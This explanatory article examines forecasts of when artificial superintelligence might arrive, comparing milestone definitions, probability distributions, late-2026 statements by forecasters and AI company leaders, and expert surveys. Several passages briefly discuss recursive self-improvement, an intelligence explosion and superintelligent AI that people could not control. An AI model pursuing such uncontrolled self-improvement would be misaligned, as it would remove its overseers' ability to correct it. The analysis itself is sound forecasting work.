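# Is artificial superintelligence imminent? The evidence on timelines and the case for withholding judgment

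## What superintelligence means and what a timeline forecast says

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to business strategy and scientific research. The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how it might arise. A machine good enough at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one still, faster each time. He called this an intelligence explosion.

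As of December 2026, no public AI system meets that definition. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies disagree about how soon one will. Some expect superintelligence in 2027, others expect it decades later, and some doubt that it will come in this form at all.

Bostrom's definition has two requirements, breadth ("virtually all domains") and a wide margin over humans ("greatly exceeds"). A chess program has the margin, but only in one domain. An AI that could do everything an average office worker does, about as well, would have the breadth but not the margin. Much of the confusion about dates comes from people setting these requirements at different levels and then comparing their forecasts as if they had used the same ones.

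### The milestones

The better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition more exact than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. It adopts one close to OpenAI's, under which an AGI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition compares an AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. On that scale GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores 57 percent, with a serious deficit in long-term memory.

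Surveys need more precise wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 others about "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation. They asked both groups to judge when machines could do the work, regardless of whether employers chose to use them. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time. But the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

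The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has mostly replaced the term "AGI" with a progression of narrower terms. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets these out. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches the Automated Coder level when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the same choice, with researchers in place of engineers. It also uses the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which covers nearly all cognitive tasks.

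| Milestone | Range of work | Level | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Programming inside an AI company | The company would rather lose its human engineers than AI's help with coding | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research as a whole | The company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
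| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Most cognitive tasks, or most economically valuable work | Roughly human; definitions vary | Sarma and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Better than top human experts | Lifland and colleagues |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Far above the best humans | Bostrom |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
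| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |

The rows are ordered from the narrowest range of work to the widest, so ASI does not come last. The order is not a prediction about which milestone will come first. "Every task", read literally, includes physical work such as wiring a house, which a superintelligence could not do without good robots. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but forgot it when they thought about tasks.

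"Far above the best humans" is still vague, and the AI Futures Project has tried to pin it down. Its rule is easiest to see for AI research. Take the researchers at a company, and express how good anyone is by the number of standard deviations, *s*, that separates them from the median colleague. A superintelligent researcher is then one for which

*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)).

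If the best human researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it. On a normal curve, about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the median, so the rule only makes sense if one imagines drawing researchers from an endless supply of parallel Earths, as the group proposes. For ASI, the group applies the same rule across virtually all cognitive tasks, interpreting "virtually all" as 95 percent of the jobs that Americans can do remotely. This makes the concept precise but not measurable, because nobody can test a system against people who do not exist.

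### Far ahead in one field, behind in another

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The language's developers and users certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), but people do not yet fully understand it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reran the checks without an error and began a guide for human readers, which at 265 pages still left thirteen steps unproved.

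Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the same day in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had given six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet".

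One could argue that superintelligence has arrived in mathematics, but the Riemann Hypothesis proof is a weak example because the AI had expert help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine account that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. The same account contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, which are closer to unaided machine work because most came from a single prompt.

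The public models plainly don't meet the standard of "virtually all domains". If their weak spots shrink without vanishing, two people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the system is superintelligent, because one weights domains by the number of jobs and the other by economic value, or because one allows a few exceptions. To that extent, the question is about how to define the word.

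The question is about what AI can do as well as what words mean. When a company could do without human researchers depends in part on whether an AI can tell a promising research direction from a dull one.

### Reading a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Hardly anyone who makes such forecasts believes in a single date. What they have is a spread of probability over many dates, with some left over for "never". Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 spreads her belief about ASI like this (the numbers are invented):

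| ASI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 6% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her most likely year is 2028, at 14 percent. Her median, the date by which she thinks ASI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2032. She gives a 90 percent chance that it will arrive by the end of 2060. Each of these dates is a fair summary of the same opinion, though the earliest and latest are 32 years apart. She thinks it 78 percent likely that ASI will come after 2028 or not at all, so a headline saying she "predicts superintelligence in 2028" would be misleading, even if true in a sense. Her forecast has no average date because it gives some probability to ASI never arriving.

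The long tail is typical because arrival cannot come earlier than now, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for any length of time. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a real forecast of this shape for the Automated Coder. He gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by the middle of 2027, 50 percent by the middle of 2032, five years later, and 90 percent only by 2085, more than fifty years after that.

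"Imminent" has no agreed definition in this debate, so from here on it means within about five years, or by roughly the end of 2031. The forecaster in the table gives a 45 percent probability that superintelligence is imminent, and her median falls just after that window. Another forecaster could have the same median but put 5 percent on the next two years, where she puts 22 percent. For a government deciding what to do in 2027, that difference may well matter more than the shared median.

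The best-known confusion over these summaries concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In a November 2025 note, the team explained that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model that winter, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old most likely year with a central estimate from the new model, and attributed to Kokotajlo an estimate that used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is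 a real delay but a smaller one than a comparison starting from 2027 suggests.

Readers could easily make a similar mistake now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the SAR will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. They assumed that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Grace and colleagues likewise told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption when they answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. If governments agreed on a long pause next year and no milestone arrived, that would not show that either forecast was wrong.

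### Three claims that travel together

People who think superintelligence is close usually hold three beliefs, which Williams (2026) separates in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and that such systems will transform society very soon after they appear. Only the second claim is about whether superintelligence is imminent. The other two often come up in the same debate, but a person can accept any one of the three without the others.

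The claim about research concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over the coding first, so that a company can set up its experiments sooner. It then expects AI to catch up with the best humans in what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. At that point the company would have a SAR, and AI could go on improving AI without human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that recursive self-improvement does not begin at one fixed moment, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest.

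Superintelligence does not automatically follow once AI can do AI research. Better AI researchers find improvements faster, but the easy improvements are found first and the rest take more effort. An intelligence explosion requires research ability to grow faster than the difficulty, so that each advance takes less time than the one before. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025, the passage from SAR to ASI took months in some runs. In others the speedup faded, and reaching ASI required more computing power. Lifland, who expected relatively fast progress, gave a 60 percent chance at the time that ASI would come within three years of the Automated Coder, which leaves 40 percent for a longer wait or no ASI at all. ASI might also come through ordinary human research without this speedup, but much of the case for an early date depends on it.

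Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs and national security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Sarma and colleagues are right to be careful about this comparison, because software spreads much faster than factory wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right. AI could also do serious damage in cybersecurity or biology while still well short of general intelligence.

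A hypothetical example shows why the claims should be assessed separately. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to AI taking over AI research within a few years, a 60 percent chance to superintelligence following quickly if it does, and a 50 percent chance to a rapid transformation of society if both happen. This person considers no single step unlikely, but their estimate for all three together is 18 percent. Their estimate for superintelligence by that route is 36 percent, so an argument that factories and hospitals will be slow to change could lower the 18 percent without affecting the 36 percent. Williams points out that each claim also combines a view about AI's direction with a view about its speed and scale, and the objections he finds strongest are all to the speed and scale.

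## The range of positions at the end of 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate and guessed that most of the speedup came from AI itself. Over the next three weeks, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts earlier, and others explained why they would not.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 was a sudden change of view. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group ran several extrapolations and a simulation before publishing its new forecast, but it names the METR report as the biggest single influence.

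Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a similar estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three. He meant AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little hope of competing with or controlling. The estimate assumes that companies do not slow down, so his probability allowing for a slowdown must be lower.

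Patel had changed his own mind a few days before. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. He argues from the progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The models did this without showing that they can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks AI research needs those talents even less than mathematics does, because a company mostly wants recipes that make training work better and cares little why they work. He therefore expects that trying thousands of ideas and keeping the best would be very productive.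 The weak point in this argument is that training recipes are harder to check than proofs. A computer can verify a proof with little computation, but finding out whether a recipe works at scale requires training a model with it.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel calls the idea that today's models could already do most office work "totally wrong" and says he has argued for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn holds them back. His early date depends on what automated AI research would add.

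Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious. He puts a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now wrongly treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and that it is also a mistake to give it no real chance. He also complains that the METR report should not have changed people's minds so much, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. This is a fair warning about the November forecasts as a group, because several people revised their dates in the same fortnight, largely in response to the same report, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

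Some statements from that month are calculations, though they sound like forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. People disagree about whether it will compound.

### What company leaders say

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long said that superintelligence is near, usually without giving a date. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he went further on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, saying humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. He again gave no date. He also said he lacked high confidence that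 full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wants limits on how fast and how far it may go.

OpenAI's dated claim is much more modest. In June 2026 Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan that mentions March 2028, according to the Chinese news report *奥特曼押注2028* (新智元, 2026). They believe that by then AI systems may be doing a considerable share of OpenAI's research alongside its human researchers. That falls well short of a SAR, which would let a company do without human researchers.

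Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closer to naming a year. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that if the gains from adding computing power continue for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He coined that phrase in 2024 for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in many copies, so it means something close to TED-AI. Counted from June 2026, his window ends in mid-2028. By September he wanted to delay that date. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies must slow down. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also objects there to treating AI's risks as fixed odds, because they depend on what developers and governments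 choose to do.

The leaders who made these statements see models that nobody outside their companies has used, but they also have shares to sell. 新智元 notes that OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing on the day it released its plan. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses the talk of an intelligence explosion alongside Anthropic's own listing, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. However, calling for limits on one's own product is an unusual way to promote it. The statements are reasonable evidence that the leaders take an early date seriously, but they are too vague to score later as forecasts.

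### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November Patel released *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026). Patel found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ most on whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at around 20 percent, Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil traces the gap to the idea of a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion in which the supply of chips is fixed, the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed, and progress comes only from better AI getting more out of both. If this process continued through many successive tenfold gains before stalling, a company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks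 the evidence so far is too thin for high confidence.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that he expects progress to speed up, probably by a lot. Today's models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, and he expects that weakness and others to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. Patel's summary, that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", is a little stronger than Kokotajlo's own words, since he gives only slightly better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and he expects superintelligence to come after that.

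All these figures are subjective betting odds, not measurements, as Erdil's show most clearly. Patel's summary gives Erdil's estimate as around 20 percent for the period before 2029, but in the conversation Erdil says 10 to 20 percent for the next three years, a window nearly a year longer. Strictly, the longer window should have the higher probability. The discrepancy matters only if an argument depends on the difference between 15 and 20 percent.

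Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not very far apart and that, whichever is right, the world needs a workable plan and doesn't have one. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome may require a global treaty. They disagree about policy, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also discussed how AIs would treat humans if they vastly outnumbered and outthought us, and whether the fairly decent behaviour of current AIs is strong evidence about that.

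Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and direct robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040. That date is consistent with his 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 if his forecast combines a fast scenario with a slow one. If an explosion before 2029 would bring full automation soon afterwards, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points he places before 2040. The other 30 come from the 80 percent of cases without an early explosion, which implies a chance of about 38 percent (30/80) of full automation by 2040 in those cases.

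Erdil's expected wait has roughly halved, although the milestones being compared are not identical. When Patel interviewed him in 2025, the opening chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, posted by someone who had not heard the recording, says he expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, because acting capably in the world may be much harder than specialised thinking.

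### Later dates, and no dates

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then reconsidered. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people have changed their views too quickly, partly because evidence about AI research is of little use for judging other kinds of work. He does not propose a later date.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave his forecast in July, before the METR report. He was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. His median is 2038, but his 80 percent range runs from about three years to more than a century, so the median is not very informative. He would not rule out arrival within nine months. He doubts that the number of abilities AI still lacks can be judged from test scores, and he notes that the recent leaps came mostly in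 work where a computer can check the answer.

All of these people accept the question and answer "not soon" or "probably not soon". To answer "never", they would need an argument that something rules superintelligence out, and even the philosophical case against expecting it does not claim that. In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 paper, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University accepts that human-level AI seems possible in principle and that an AI superior in every dimension of intelligence is logically possible. The philosopher argues that intelligence has many dimensions, as a comparison of bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees suggests, so great skill in one is no reason to expect skill in the rest. Without a theory connecting fluent language to, say, scientific creativity or social skill, nobody has good grounds for predicting either of these from fluent language.

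The paper describes AI as good at a limited range of tasks, which looks outdated after AI's mathematical results in 2026. Its main point still holds, because solving a famous mathematics problem does not show that a model can run a hospital. The paper concludes that people lack sufficient reason to think a *useful* superintelligence is close enough to justify large risks in pursuing it. This is a narrower claim than "superintelligence is far off", and someone could accept it and still give superintelligence a 20 percent chance by 2029.

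Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that asking when superintelligence will arrive is a poor question, so placing them at the far end of a list of dates misrepresents them. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the habit of treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Averaging dates cannot produce one, because Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a date. Salvaggio similarly objects that it is unclear what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is when the thing doing the improving is a company full of people, chips and models.

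Narayanan rejects the target but still has a view about the near future. In September 2026, discussing Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is done by AI, he wrote that the chart did not imply "we're anywhere close" to an intelligence explosion or superintelligence. He expects that even if AI does all the well-specified tasks, people will keep doing the work that falls between them. But he takes fully closed-loop self-improvement seriously enough to call it a good target for regulation.

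| Who | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028, if no deliberate slowdown | Speedup at Anthropic |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if no slowdown | Current trajectory |
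| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Pace inside the companies |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely, if scaling gains last another year or two | Steady returns to computing power |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Mathematics as a preview of AI research |
| Altman | 6 December 2026 | "The singularity" | "On the eve"; no date | Rapid improvement of models |
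| Tadepalli | 22 November 2026 | TED-AI | Not likely in 2027 | Gains in AI research may not carry over |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% range from about 2029 to after 2126 | Unknown number of missing abilities |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | AI beyond any human expert; full automation | About 20% before 2029; median 2040 | Thin evidence for a software-only singularity |
| *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* | 2025 | Useful superintelligence | No good reason to think it close | Intelligence is not a single scale |
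| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025; Narayanan again in September 2026 | Reject the target | No date | Bottlenecks lie outside AI |

### The same question put to everyone

The AI Futures Project's headline date is 2027 and Erdil's is 2040, but the first is for AI that can replace AI researchers and the second is for full automation. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz hardly disagree about the chance of a SAR in 2027, which Kokotajlo puts slightly above 50 percent and Mowshowitz somewhat below.

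More of the forecasts can be compared on TED-AI, or something close to it. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that it arrives by roughly the end of 2027, and Christiano gives about 33 percent. Tadepalli says this is not likely, which is consistent with 35 percent, although the tone of his essay suggests a lower number. Kokotajlo puts the chance of arrival by about 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it around 20 percent. Ord's range implies about 10 percent by the middle of 2029 if the probability outside the range is split equally between earlier and later dates, though his milestone is somewhat different and his estimate is older.

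The thirteen-year gap therefore becomes a gap between probabilities of 20 percent and a bit over 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 4 and roughly 1 to 1. Erdil would move to about where Kokotajlo is now if he saw evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an early explosion as in one that isn't. That is strong evidence, but it isn't unreasonable to hope for that much from another year or two of watching AI companies.

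The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI can do AI research. Erdil doubts that the feedback loop will last long if the stock of chips is fixed. Tadepalli says that people with long timelines usually expect a delay between a SAR and TED-AI, because other fields need data that a company cannot generate in its own datacentre. He finds this bottleneck plausible but is undecided. Kokotajlo expects the delay to be short, because faster research would soon produce AI that learns from much less data. The METR report cannot resolve this disagreement, because METR studied the speed of AI development at one company, not what a SAR could learn about medicine or management.

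## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their record

The few forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 are mostly known for their strong views about AI. Surveys avoid that problem by asking a whole profession the same question. The typical answer has been decades later than the dates debated that November.

### What AI researchers expect

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, which produced the dates of 2047 and 2116, the team wrote to around 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15 percent) took part. The team tried to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

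In 2016 the pooled answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of 296 researchers conducted in 2019, also gave 2060. In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date fell to 2047. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved further. It went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025 for the first general AI system, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

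A newer wave surveyed 1,580 researchers at the end of 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these answers are two years old, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

The date 2047 comes from an average and is not necessarily the typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50 percent. Three researchers who gave 90, 50 and 10 percent by 2047 would therefore produce the same result as three who all gave 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. The answers varied very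 widely, and the researchers seem not to know it. When some of them were asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10 percent answered "a lot".

The averaged curve also gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so as of 2023 the profession considered its arrival by next year possible but unlikely.

None of these dates is for superintelligence. The survey's closest question was how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent. If high-level machine intelligence comes in 2047 and the wait is about 25 years, an even chance of superintelligence falls in the 2070s, though this is only a rough combination of two separate answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a similar delay in an older survey, *Future Progress in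 Artificial Intelligence*, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later.

Researchers' survey answers about what happens after human-level AI have hardly changed since 2016, while their forecast date for human-level AI has moved by more than a decade. They have seen much evidence about how fast AI is progressing toward that level and, until very recently, almost none about what follows.

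### Two questions, 69 years apart

The gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation recurs across samples, exceeding sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected AI to do everything better than people and then go largely unused for several generations. Probably very few of them do, and several differences within the questionnaire could have led them to imply it.

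People asked about occupations first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They dated full automation only after considering these hard cases. People asked about tasks had no such preliminary questions, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. Even Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the question expressly excluded.

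Round numbers may also have played a part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation in the 2016 wave were a 10 percent chance in 50 years, 50 percent in 100 and 90 percent in 200. These look more like ways of expressing "a very long time" than estimates. The survey kept its questions almost unchanged from wave to wave, which helps in tracking opinion but makes it impossible to tell from the results how much each cause contributes.

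A much smaller change, to the format of the answers, also made a large difference. Half the respondents gave the years in which they thought a milestone would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, while the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who gave years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, and their estimate of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

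The pooled dates are also inconsistent with each other. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050, 27 years away, yet they expected it to do *every* task better than human workers by 2047. One could reply that solving such problems is hardly a normal task for a human worker, but most people who think about a machine that can do everything probably don't check that idea against a list of specific tasks.

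For these reasons, the change between survey waves is better evidence than the dates themselves. Identical wording should distort the answers by roughly the same amount each time, so the large shift toward earlier dates reflects a real change in researchers' views. In 2023, even the question format that produces later dates gave earlier ones than the two formats combined had in 2022.

The 15 percent response rate worries some readers more than the wording does. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers with little concern about AI's risks would not have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that 95 percent of those who started it finished, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median for extinction risk as everyone else. This answers the concern well for the risk estimates, but the clearest known bias in the dates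 probably makes them slightly later than a fully representative sample would give. People who took their first degree in Asia expect high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others do, and they were less likely to respond.

### The standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, instead surveys the same panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people from industry, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events.

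Its first results made news because they conflicted with what company leaders were promising. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The Institute presented that figure in *Introducing LEAP*, but a reader objected that the summary misreported the question, so it is probably best not to rely on the figure.

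The panel's later question about AGI is clearer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent chance and, on the same condition, expects it in 2047.

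The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, but people usually quote it without that condition. The panel put the chance of arrival this century at 80 percent, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Linear interpolation between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2057. The same calculation gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 must be lower. This treats the two medians as if the same person gave both, which may not be true, but it shows how much the condition matters.

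A footnote to the Institute's post describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

The 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in the summer of 2025 had changed their views only a little. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The survey closed on 11 May, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, so it cannot show whether the panel would have moved as the November forecasters did.

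### How recent forecasts have scored

The best-known forecasting error comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance by 2025 of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Their central estimate for the date of a win was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, according to Gizmodo. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

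Anyone who makes hundreds of forecasts should occasionally see a 2.3 percent event happen. A tendency to miss in the same direction matters more, and recent forecasts have shown one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders a little faster. Todd suggests that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

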